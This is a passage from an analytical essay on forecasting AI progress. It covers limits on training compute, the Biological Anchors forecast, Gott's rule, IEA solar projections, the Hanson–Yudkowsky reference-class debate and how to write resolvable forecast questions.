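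| What the forecaster extends | Length of training runs | Actual compute, and compute if every run lasted a year |
| Runs reach the limit | May 2027 | March 2029 |

Raising the limit from 8.6 months to 12 explains only about half of the 22-month difference, because runs that lengthen by 1.4x a year take one year to grow that much. The rest comes from the method and the data. In the one-year version, actual training compute grows 4.8x a year and compute at a fixed duration grows 3.2x, which implies that runs lengthen by 1.5x a year. But the 3.2x estimate is based on only 19 models, and its interval is 2.3x to 4.3x.

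Neither limit is physical. The nine-month limit would rise to a year if algorithms improved 2x a year instead of 3x, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for that rate runs from 2x to 6x. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* reports that two of the model's assumptions are false, although past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of its limits. It still predicts that a limit of about a year will be roughly binding.

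A commenter on *The longest training run* argued that a run already under way can benefit from new hardware and software almost as much as a new one. If that were completely true, developers would gain nothing by waiting, and the argument for a limit on run length would fail. Epoch AI partly agrees, because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run. Competition still favors shorter runs, because a company that trains for a year has nothing new to release in the meantime.

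### Power, chips, money and data

Even if developers can use more chips to make up for shorter runs, they still need to buy and power those chips. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined the supply of power, chips and data, and the delays in moving data between chips. For each constraint, it made a conservative estimate of the largest possible training run, assuming a duration of two to nine months. It suggested that another advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was possible by 2030, but largely left open whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

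Power has so far caused delays but hasn't stopped the growth. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forecast made before that model's release, argued that the next tenfold increase in chips would need a data centre of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, which did not exist and would take years to build. By November 2026 the largest data centres were approaching a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI, and companies could build one that size in about two years. The largest known site had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Nesov's estimate for Abilene in 2026 comes to 1.1 million, so the buildout has at least kept pace with his figures.

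Keeping pace until 2028 may be harder. Nesov's trend implies a training system equivalent to about 15 million H100s by then. Meta's Hyperion, one of the largest planned sites, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so staying on the trend would require linking several sites of that size.

Chip supply limits the industry as a whole more than it limits the leading AI companies, which can still take a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their computing power grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Well before then, their growth has to slow towards the rate at which factories add chips.

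The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that supply was already tight. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter of that year, so at least one buyer could afford to pay more. A forecaster who based the limit on spending on 2025 revenue would have set it too low.

Money is a tighter limit for the whole industry. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. If each dollar also buys 1.49x as much computing as the year before, computing grows 2.5x a year, the same rate as AI chip sales have grown. For computing to grow 4x a year, spending would have to rise 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2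 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

Text may run short sooner. Many large models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They need less compute to reach a given quality but more data. Nesov estimates that a very sparse one trains best on about 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 40 for a model that uses all of its parameters. At a fixed 240 tokens per active parameter, the data needed grows with the square root of training compute, so a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations needs about 400 trillion tokens and one of 5 × 10²⁸ needs about 1,400 trillion.

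The largest data sets that developers had disclosed by the spring of 2025 contained 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Experiments suggest that repeating text up to five times is nearly as good as having new text, and that up to 15 repetitions help somewhat. Five passes through 40 trillion tokens make 200 trillion, half of what the smaller run needs. A reader pointed out that the experiments used data sets of less than a trillion tokens, so repetition might help less at larger sizes. But developers can also train on video or artificial data, or use the compute for practice on problems with checkable answers.

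A physical limit lies somewhat further off. The more chips work on one run, the more time they spend passing data to each other. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, three-month runs become inefficient beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest run on record when Epoch AI compiled its summary, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The limit is 40 times higher, or 2.3 years of growth at 5x a year. Longer runs would raise this limit, which is another reason a forecaster can't treat the parts as independent.

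### The case for a slowdown before 2030

Growth would continue at very different rates depending on which limit was reached. The next table starts with growth of 5x a year and removes one source of growth at a time, assuming each stops immediately.

| What stops growing | Growth factor left | Growth over four years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5x a year | 625x | None |
| Duration | 3.6x a year | 163x | 4x |
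| Also the largest runs' share of world compute | 2.5x a year | 39x | 16x |
| Also spending on chips | 1.4x a year | 4x | 160x |

Nesov's argument is mainly about the last row. He estimated that the cost of a leading training system was growing 2.35x a year, from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Spending $770 billion seemed impossible to him unless AI had become far more useful by then. If spending stops growing around 2028, training systems will improve only as fast as computing gets cheaper. Their speed would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov changed this date to 2045 after the exchange about his assumptions.

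Nesov's forecast is conditional on AI disappointing for two decades, which he did not particularly expect but couldn't rule out. It also describes a slowdown, which is easy to confuse with a halt. Epoch AI notes that even if spending stays flat, the stock of chips can keep growing for years, chips will still improve, and companies can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why growth might slow even while investors remain willing to pay. They will want to see what one generation of AI earns before they fund the next, and each generation takes longer to build.

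| What a larger scale requires | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The best guess in that 2025 analysis was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, though a smaller effect was also plausible. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and extending the simple trend of 2.2x a year from there gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times moved that date to around 2035.

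So far, spending has sped up instead. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This shows that investors haven't yet waited for one generation's returns before funding the next. It doesn't refute the argument, because new chip factories, which take the longest to build, matter only at larger scales.

The philosopher Toby Ord focuses on what developers get for their compute. In his view, pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had stopped scaling up. Developers had turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly because most of its gains come from models reasoning for longer before they answer, which raises the cost of each answer. He expects appreciable slowing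 from 2027.

Ord's critics reply that the cost need not be permanent, because developers can select a model's best long answers and train the next model on them. They also dispute what the pause in pre-training means. OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, and some commentators declared that scaling was over. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* counters that even the richest companies had to wait for data centres. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Later models should help to show whether the pause came from construction delays, which end when the data centres are ready, or from poor returns, which would persist.

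### From slower compute to slower AI

A slowdown in compute would also affect AI capabilities, but forecasters disagree about how much. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the effect on METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas become harder to find. After a few months of adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. The horizon's growth rate is then also proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

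They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% horizon of one month is delayed by seven years, because more of the growth needed to reach it has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Past time horizons can't confirm that compute is the cause, because compute and horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. The data fit equally well if the horizon depends on compute, on time or on both. The cost formula that combined time with production failed for the same reason. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families in which models of different sizes share nearly the same algorithms. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation in log horizons. This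 supports the first half of the model but doesn't test the second half, that algorithms improve in proportion to compute.

Progress since 2024 does not fit well with a fixed ratio between growth in compute and growth in time horizons. METR's doubling time for horizons was 196 days over the whole series but 89 days from 2024, while Epoch AI still describes growth in training compute since 2020 with a single rate of about 5x a year. Horizons seem to have sped up without a similar change in compute, probably because developers found a new way to train models. Another new method could speed up progress during a compute slowdown, or the gains from a one-off method could run out and make the slowdown in progress worse.

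METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the horizon's growth somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the difference. It also predicts that AI will automate much AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out AI labour driving progress in this way. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduced the horizon's growth rate by about 45%.

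The timing is also open to dispute. One of Nesov's readers guessed that even if companies stopped adding compute and staff, progress in algorithms would take two or three years to slow to half its rate, because the companies would learn to use what they had more effectively. On that view, a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, so rapid progress in 2029 wouldn't prove that compute no longer matters.

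### The clock speeds that never came

Around 2001, the semiconductor industry projected in its roadmaps that processor clock speeds would keep rising, to levels that heat later made impractical. Breaking the trend into its causes would have helped. The heat from a square millimetre of chip is the number of transistors multiplied by the energy of each switch and the number of switches per second. Under Dennard scaling, the energy per switch fell fast enough to offset the growth in the other two.

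That depended on engineers lowering the voltage in each generation. With a fixed voltage, the heat would be 32 times as high after five generations. A forecaster who asked how far the voltage could fall would have had a reason to doubt the clock-speed trend before the data showed any slowdown, which past clock speeds alone would not have provided.

But a correct forecast of clock speeds could still have led to a wrong one for computing as a whole. Designers used the extra transistors for more cores, and GPUs used parallel work so well that they became about 1,000 times as fast on AI tasks in a decade. Breaking the clock-speed trend into its causes revealed its limit, but didn't show that parallel processing could keep making computing faster.

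### The Biological Anchors forecast

The best-known decomposition in AI forecasting had the opposite problem. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on society. She first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then forecast how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. The most likely dates centred on the 2050s.

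Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviewed the forecast. It relied on John Crox's comparison of Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data up to 2025 and companies' plans. In the table, effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the 2.8x follows from the other two forecasts.

| | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, from Epoch AI's figures |
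|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8x a year | 3.6x a year |
| Algorithms | 1.3x a year | 3.0x a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |

On a log scale, about three-quarters of the gap comes from algorithms. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years gives a 16-fold improvement in ten years, while improving 3x a year gives 59,000-fold. Her 2020 forecasts for the growth of spending and the falling price of computing were close, even though a boom in data centres was not an obvious prediction then. Crox's figures move Davidson's date for artificial general intelligence to 2030.

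Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers. In 2019, the best model needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet had needed in 2012, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on improving a narrow benchmark but not on improving an AI that nobody has built. Even at the unadjusted rate, the compute required would have fallen only about 180-fold in ten years. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

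Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part. An early critic, writing as nostalgebraist, noticed that it relied on one paper, though he thought the model depended mostly on Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research objected that using fixed values for such parts made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

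Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad input spoiled the result. Some readers disagreed. One suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable date, and that Cotra would have offset a faster rate of algorithmic progress with slower assumptions elsewhere. The reader noted that she later shortened her forecast through several changes, none of them a simple increase in that rate. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose the rate, because hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed. The evidence fits both his explanation and the reader's.

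Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the report's method when it was new, expecting some new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander says no such shift has happened, while others count reasoning models as one because they let developers get better answers by using more compute after training. Whether reasoning models are a new approach or just a better algorithm is partly a question of wording. The more important question for the forecast is whether a multiplier on training compute can represent their effect.

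The revised date of 2030 has not been tested. Alexander notes that it matches current opinion, but the same people may have shaped both. The date's most important input, the rate of algorithmic progress, is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 2x to 6x a year compounds over ten years to anything from 1,000-fold to 60-million-fold. In contrast, Alexander reports that dropping all of Cotra's comparisons except the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes her estimates. People argued about those comparisons for years, but the rate of algorithmic progress deserved more of the attention.

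## Judging how long a trend will last when its causes are unclear

Breaking a trend into its causes works only if forecasters can identify and measure those causes. Nobody has a good account of why AI algorithms improve as fast as they do, so nobody can calculate when their improvement will slow down. Forecasters can still use general evidence about how long trends last, starting with the trend's age.

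### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for such cases in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The rule assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its existence.

1. Let a be the thing's age and T its total duration. If the moment is random, a/T is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1.
2. The thing lasts at least t longer if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + t).
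3. The probability of that is a/(a + t).

A rule often called Lindy's law gives something a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The name comes from a New York restaurant where comedians guessed how long shows would run.

In May 2026 Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in the Astral Codex Ten essay that mocked premature S-curves. He argued that people who distrust every detailed model of AI progress still need a default expectation. He dated the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. The rule then gives a 7/9 chance that the trend lasts another two years and a 22% chance that it ends sooner. He counted any change in the trend's shape as an end, including a speedup, so the chance of a slowdown within two years is lower than 22%.

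The result depends heavily on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when AlexNet appeared | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when reasoning models appeared | 2 years | 50% |

These figures don't necessarily conflict. The faster progress since 2024 could end while the slower growth since 2012 continues, so a forecaster has to specify which trend the question is about. But if two people both mean "the scaling of AI" and date its start to different years, they can't use the rule to determine who is right.

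Alexander also describes the rule as saying that a process continues "on average" about as long as it already has. In Gott's formula, that length is the median remaining time, while the mean is infinite because of the small chance that the process lasts extremely long. If the seven-year-old trend were certain to end within another 20 years, the mean remaining time would be about 9 years. With a limit of 1,000 years, it would be about 35.

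This is a good reason to quote medians and probabilities instead of means. The choice of words can also change the forecast. A similar formula, (a/(a + t))², does make the mean remaining time equal to the age, and it gives a 40% chance that the AI trend ends within two years, almost twice Alexander's figure.

### What the rule's tests show

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports a test of the rule. On the day his original paper appeared, he listed the 44 plays and musicals running in New York and the 313 heads of state and government in power. For each, the rule gave a 95% range for the remaining time, from 1/39 of the time already elapsed to 39 times that time. Forty of the shows had since closed, all within their ranges. Of the 312 leaders whose outcome was known, the range was right for 295, or 94.6%.

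Those are impressive results for a formula with a single input, but the ranges are very wide. For the seven-year-old AI trend, the 95% range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years. The tests Gott reports check the 95% range, whereas Alexander's 22% depends on how probability is distributed within it.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves objects to the derivation itself. He accepts that about half of all things observed at random moments are in the first half of their lives, but he argues that this holds for the group as a whole, including the young and the old. Once a forecaster knows a particular thing's age, the forecast should depend on how long things of that kind usually last.

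To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department in 1999, and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined, although his rule implied an expected profit of $3,000 on the six bets. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

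Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the rule should work for a random dog or for all 24 together. He is right that the oldest dogs were not a fair test of the rule's average success. But Caves's objection still applies to forecasts about AI, because a forecaster always asks about one particular trend whose age is known. Without knowing how long such trends usually last, the forecaster can't tell whether this one is near its end or still early in its life.

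Caves and Gott largely agree about what to do in that situation. Caves shows that the rule follows from a prior under which no length of time is special, and he calls it the best bet when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale. They disagree about how often forecasters are that ignorant. Caves thinks some relevant time scale is easy to find for most human institutions and inventions.

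Gott's own example of Bill Clinton shows how much such knowledge can help. In May 1993, Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Accounting for constitutional limits and the chances of death, resignation and re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served another 2,795 days. A forecaster who knows something about the limits to compute should likewise use that knowledge in place of the trend's age.

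The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful for AI. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. People tend to be most interested in a trend when it has just begun, sped up or apparently stalled, so forecasts made then are not made at random moments either. For example, someone who began following METR's time horizons because they had suddenly accelerated did not start at a random moment.

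### When one technology replaces another

Another reason to expect a trend to continue is that a series of technologies may drive it. Each may follow an S-curve, but a new one can take over when the old one levels off, so the overall trend can last much longer than any one of them. Forecasters can easily overlook this because they can already see the old technology's limits, while its replacement may not exist yet.

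The average rate of progress depends heavily on when each replacement arrives. Suppose each technology brings a tenfold improvement over five years and then stops. Progress averages 1.58x a year if the next technology is always ready, but only 1.26x a year if each replacement arrives five years late, with no improvement during the wait. The argument is a reason to expect another technology, but not evidence of when it will arrive.

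The argument holds for the number of transistors on a chip but fails for clock speed. Transistor counts kept growing for decades as manufacturers changed the materials, the way they printed the circuits and the transistor's shape, which went from flat to one with a raised fin in the early 2010s. Clock speeds stalled in the 2000s because nothing replaced the voltage cuts that had made their growth possible.

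Air speed records are a clearer case of a succession of technologies that ended. Propeller aircraft raised the official record from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, or about 9% a year. Jets then raised it by about 4% a year, to about 3,530 km/h in July 1976, when an SR-71 spy plane set the record that still stands. Alexander counts three or four generations of technology here and says nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop the next one.

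A forecaster applying Gott's rule in 1976 would have given the 70-year-old trend a 50% chance of lasting another 70 years and only a 1.4% chance of ending within one year. The forecast's failure shows that a long succession of technologies can end without warning in the data. But one failure doesn't refute a probability, particularly when the date was chosen in hindsight.

Rockets were faster, and had taken the X-15 past 7,000 km/h in 1967. But a larger aircraft carried the X-15 into the air, and the official record is for aircraft that take off under their own power. The trend in air speed therefore ended partly because of which aircraft counted. Anyone who expects a new technology to extend a trend should check that it would improve the same quantity and that someone would have a reason to pay for it.

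### Solar forecasts that flattened too early

Forecasters have also predicted an end to growth that then continued for years. The best-documented case is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the agency's projections for solar power since 2002 against actual installations.

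In his graph, actual installations climb steeply, while each projection starts from the latest figure and stays roughly flat. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, notes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised the starting point every year but hardly changed the slope.

The IEA's solar forecasts were far too low. According to Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, the agency forecast in its 2010 outlook that the world would have 294 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2030, and the world had passed that by 2016. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) reports that in early 2016 the agency expected additions of 50 GW a year. The world added 97 GW in 2017.

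Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, found that the IEA had predicted solar growth of 16% to 32% a year for 1998 to 2010, when the actual average was 38%. Even the most optimistic scenarios, which the environmental group Greenpeace published from 2007 to 2010, were too low, and a general dislike of solar power can't explain that error. Creutzig blames models that underestimated both government support and how much costs would fall as production grew.

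In effect, the agency's defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports that in 2015 the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said the projections reflected the government support in place on the day the agency made them. He added that the projections for hydropower and wind, which made up 95% of those for renewables, had been "on the dot".

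Part of this dispute is about wording. A statement about what would happen under today's policies isn't wrong just because governments later adopt new ones. But other researchers have often used the IEA's scenarios to calibrate their own models, so a scenario can have the effect of a forecast even if the IEA doesn't call it one.

The defence also doesn't explain why growth should stop under constant policies. Koomey points out that the agency's central scenario assumed governments would renew existing policies when they expired. Solar panels had become 20% to 25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, so even constant yearly additions would have kept lowering the price and attracting more buyers.

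The scenarios that start from a climate goal are harder still to defend. In the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, but the world already installed 593 GW in 2024. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland, who studied all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, describe this scenario in a column for pv magazine.

### The agency's case against extrapolation

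The IEA explained its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, which followed its 2018 outlook. If yearly solar additions kept growing 27% a year, as they had for the previous five years, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all power plants built in 2015. But the combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. The agency warned that the market might stagnate or decline without more ambitious policies.

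The next table compares that exponential with additions that stay at their 2017 level, a simplified version of the flat lines in Hoekstra's graph. The figures for actual additions come from two PV Tech articles, *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* and *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

| Yearly solar additions | 2020 | 2025 |
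|---|---|---|
| Growth of 27% a year from 2017 | 199 GW | 656 GW |
| No growth after 2017 | 97 GW | 97 GW |
| Actual | Almost 135 GW | More than 600 GW |

In 2020 the exponential was too high by a factor of about 1.5 and the flat line was too low by a factor of about 1.4, so the flat line was slightly closer. By 2025 the exponential was less than 10% too high, while the flat line was too low by a factor of more than 6. A slow year or two early on was therefore not evidence that growth had ended.

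The IEA again expects a plateau in yearly solar additions. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expects them to fall slightly between 2026 and 2028. In the two scenarios that TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* describes, additions average 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035.

The agency's record is a reason to doubt those figures, but not to assume the opposite. Its past outlooks shared methods and assumptions, so twenty low projections are closer to one repeated mistake than to twenty independent ones. Growth of 27% a year can't last much longer either, because by 2035 it would mean adding about 6,500 GW in a single year, more than twice the world's total solar capacity at the end of 2025.

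Solar power also shows how a total can keep growing while some of its parts level off. The Breakthrough Institute saw signs of stalling in Italy, Greece, Germany and Spain by the late 2010s, but China accounted for 75% of the growth in solar deployment over the five years to 2017. Someone who studied only the early European markets would have had good evidence of a plateau there and wrongly concluded that solar was leveling off worldwide.

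### How people extend a curve by eye

Psychologists have found that people tend to extend curves too cautiously even without an energy model. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people exponentially growing series as numbers or graphs and asked them to estimate later values. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, the value five steps later is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help, nor did everyday experience with growing quantities.

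These experiments tested whether people could continue a mathematical rule, so there was a correct answer, but real trends may stop following the rule. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, studied the habit of forecasting less change than a straight continuation of the data implies. People did this with steep trends, but with shallow trends they forecast too much change. Failing to move far enough from the last data point alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it would make people forecast too little change for every trend. Harvey and Reimers argue that people have adapted to a world in which steep trends usually flatten.

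Damping is therefore reasonable when the trend belongs to a group whose members often level off and the forecaster wants to be right on average. If a quantity has doubled every year for seven years and will stop growing when the trend ends, Gott's rule implies that it will double 4.9 times on average over the next seven years, instead of seven. But the trend will more likely than not still hold at any date less than seven years away, so the median forecast for that date equals the undamped one.

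Two forecasters who agree on every probability could still draw different curves if one reports the average and the other the median. They should check whether they are reporting the same statistic before accusing each other of wishful thinking or of misunderstanding exponentials.

### Choosing a comparison class

Gott could narrow his range for Clinton because American presidents were an obvious group to compare him with. Statisticians call such a group a comparison class or reference class. For a new technology, people often disagree about which class it belongs to, and the choice can determine the forecast.

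The best-known example is a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they both wrote for. They disagreed about whether advanced AI would transform the world through broad economic growth or through one system that suddenly pulled ahead of everyone else.

Hanson extrapolated from the history of economic growth. In his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years after farming began and every 15 years in the industrial era. The growth rate jumped about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. A third jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Even with growth that fast, Hanson expected the gains from AI to be spread widely, because many people and firms had shared in the earlier jumps.

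Yudkowsky extrapolated from the history of intelligence. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce complex brains. A human brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's then made science and industry possible comparatively quickly. He concluded that modest improvements in the design of a mind can have abrupt effects. An AI that could improve its own design would use each improvement to help make the next, so a single project might get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

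Each objected to the other's choice of history. Yudkowsky argued that farming and industry had both come from human brains that hardly changed, so Hanson's class left out the thing AI would change. Hanson distrusted conclusions drawn from concepts Yudkowsky had devised himself, and preferred concepts economists had already tested on many cases.

More historical data would not have helped much. Hanson's pattern contains two jumps and Yudkowsky's main example happened once, so neither provides enough past cases to test a forecasting method. AI also resembles both in some respects, and deciding which resemblance matters first requires a theory of how AI will develop.

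Developments since 2008 give only indirect evidence. Some commentators think the large role of computing power in AI progress fits Hanson's view better, because it makes progress depend on investment and not just on a few clever ideas. Others reply that better algorithms have contributed about as much. The economy does not yet double within months, and no lone AI project has yet overtaken the world, so the main disagreement remains open.

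A forecaster can at least write down a rule for which cases belong in the reference class before seeing the forecast it produces. "Trends in computing", for example, includes mostly cases of long-lasting growth, while "records for the performance of machines" also includes air speed. If broadening the rule slightly changes the forecast greatly, the forecaster should report both results.

A forecaster who is unsure which class of trends to use can weight several classes, just as they can weight several curves. Suppose that 10% of trends in one class end within five years, compared with 50% in another, and that the forecaster finds the two equally suitable. The combined chance that the trend ends within five years is 30%. If it survives all five years, the weight on the longer-lasting class rises only from 50% to 64%.

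## Organising a forecasting debate so that it can be settled

In the 2021 debate about transistor density and energy, the main critic wanted to bet against the original forecast but couldn't tell what the bet would be about. The original post warned readers to distrust announcements that Moore's law was ending, but also said it might well end soon, or suddenly. The critic asked for the author's probabilities and suggested starting with the forecast for operations per joule.

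The post's author was more pessimistic than the critic about operations per joule. The author replied that density alone would not quite improve tenfold by 2028, and that energy per switch improves more slowly than density. If they had rushed into a bet on operations per joule, each would have taken the side the other was supposed to hold. It took them several more comments to find their main disagreement, which was whether power already limited GPU design.

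### From an argument to a question

A debate can reach that point sooner if the two sides look for their disagreement before they bet on it. The following order works for most disputes about a trend:

1. Each side restates the other's forecast, with its reasons, until the other accepts the summary.
2. They go through the six steps of an extrapolation, from stating the quantity to examining causes, and mark where they part.
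3. They look for cruxes, questions whose answer would change the mind of at least one side.
4. They turn the cruxes into forecast questions with resolution criteria, the written rules that say which source and which value will decide.
5. Each side records a full probability distribution for every question.
6. They fix a date on which to review the forecasts.
7. They score the answers with a proper scoring rule.

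Restating the other side's view comes first because it exposes disputes over wording, which need no forecast to settle, and arguments that one side has never understood. Two forecasters at AI Futures Project use the same model and data but expect AI to automate coding at different dates. One listed the parameters on which they differ and admitted to not fully understanding one of the other's arguments. That forecaster attributed their biggest difference outside the model to intuition. The colleague thinks extending the progress of coding agents suggests 2027 or perhaps 2028, while the forecaster who made the list thinks it suggests a later date.

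Nobody can refute an intuition, but the two forecasters can use a list like this to see where more data would not help. If they already agree on METR's measurements, for example, arguing about them for another month won't bring their forecast dates closer together.

### What makes a question a crux

Two forecasters again expect growth of 5x and 2.5x a year, this time in training compute. They discuss whether it will grow at least 45-fold in three years, which is about midway between their forecasts on a log scale. One proposed crux is whether the largest cloud companies will raise their capital spending by at least half next year. The 5x forecaster gives that increase in spending an 80% chance, and the 2.5x forecaster gives it 25%.

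| Chance of 45-fold growth in three years | 5x forecaster | 2.5x forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| If spending rises by half | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| If it doesn't | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The question is worth asking because either answer would bring the two forecasters closer. If both would keep their current forecasts whatever the companies spent, the question would not be a crux, however much people argued about it.

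In each column, today's forecast must equal the average of the two later forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is. For the 5x forecaster, that is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. A forecaster who says that higher spending would make them much more confident, but that lower spending would change nothing, has made a mistake.

### Writing the resolution criterion

Even a good crux can end in a quarrel if the two sides haven't agreed on who measures the answer and how, as the 2021 forecast for operations per joule showed. For the growth of training compute over one year, a usable criterion might read:

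"The answer is yes if the highest training compute of any language model released by 31 October 2027 is at least 3.5 times the highest of any released by 31 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's database as it stands on 31 January 2028. If the database no longer exists, a person both sides have named decides from public estimates."

The three-month delay gives analysts time to estimate the newest models. Taking both figures from the same edition of the database prevents a revision of the older estimate from being mistaken for growth. The named person is included because sources sometimes disappear or change.

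*Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, a question on a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, has a rule for a change in the test. The market was to be settled by METR's headline result, but its rules stated that METR would probably add harder tasks at some point. If the new tasks made results too difficult to compare with those of mid-2025, the market could be cancelled without a winner. METR did change its task suite in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon. Without this rule, traders would have argued over whether a better model or a different test had caused the increase.

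Long rules also have a drawback, since fewer people read them. One of the two bettors in a bet on the market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* added hundreds of words of clarification to it. They cover partial credit, running time, how to translate problems into formal language, and whether a company may submit the best of a hundred attempts. The bettor expected most of these points never to arise. The largest source of confusion was simply whether the deadline was the 2025 contest in July or the end of that year.

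### How long the worked example takes to resolve

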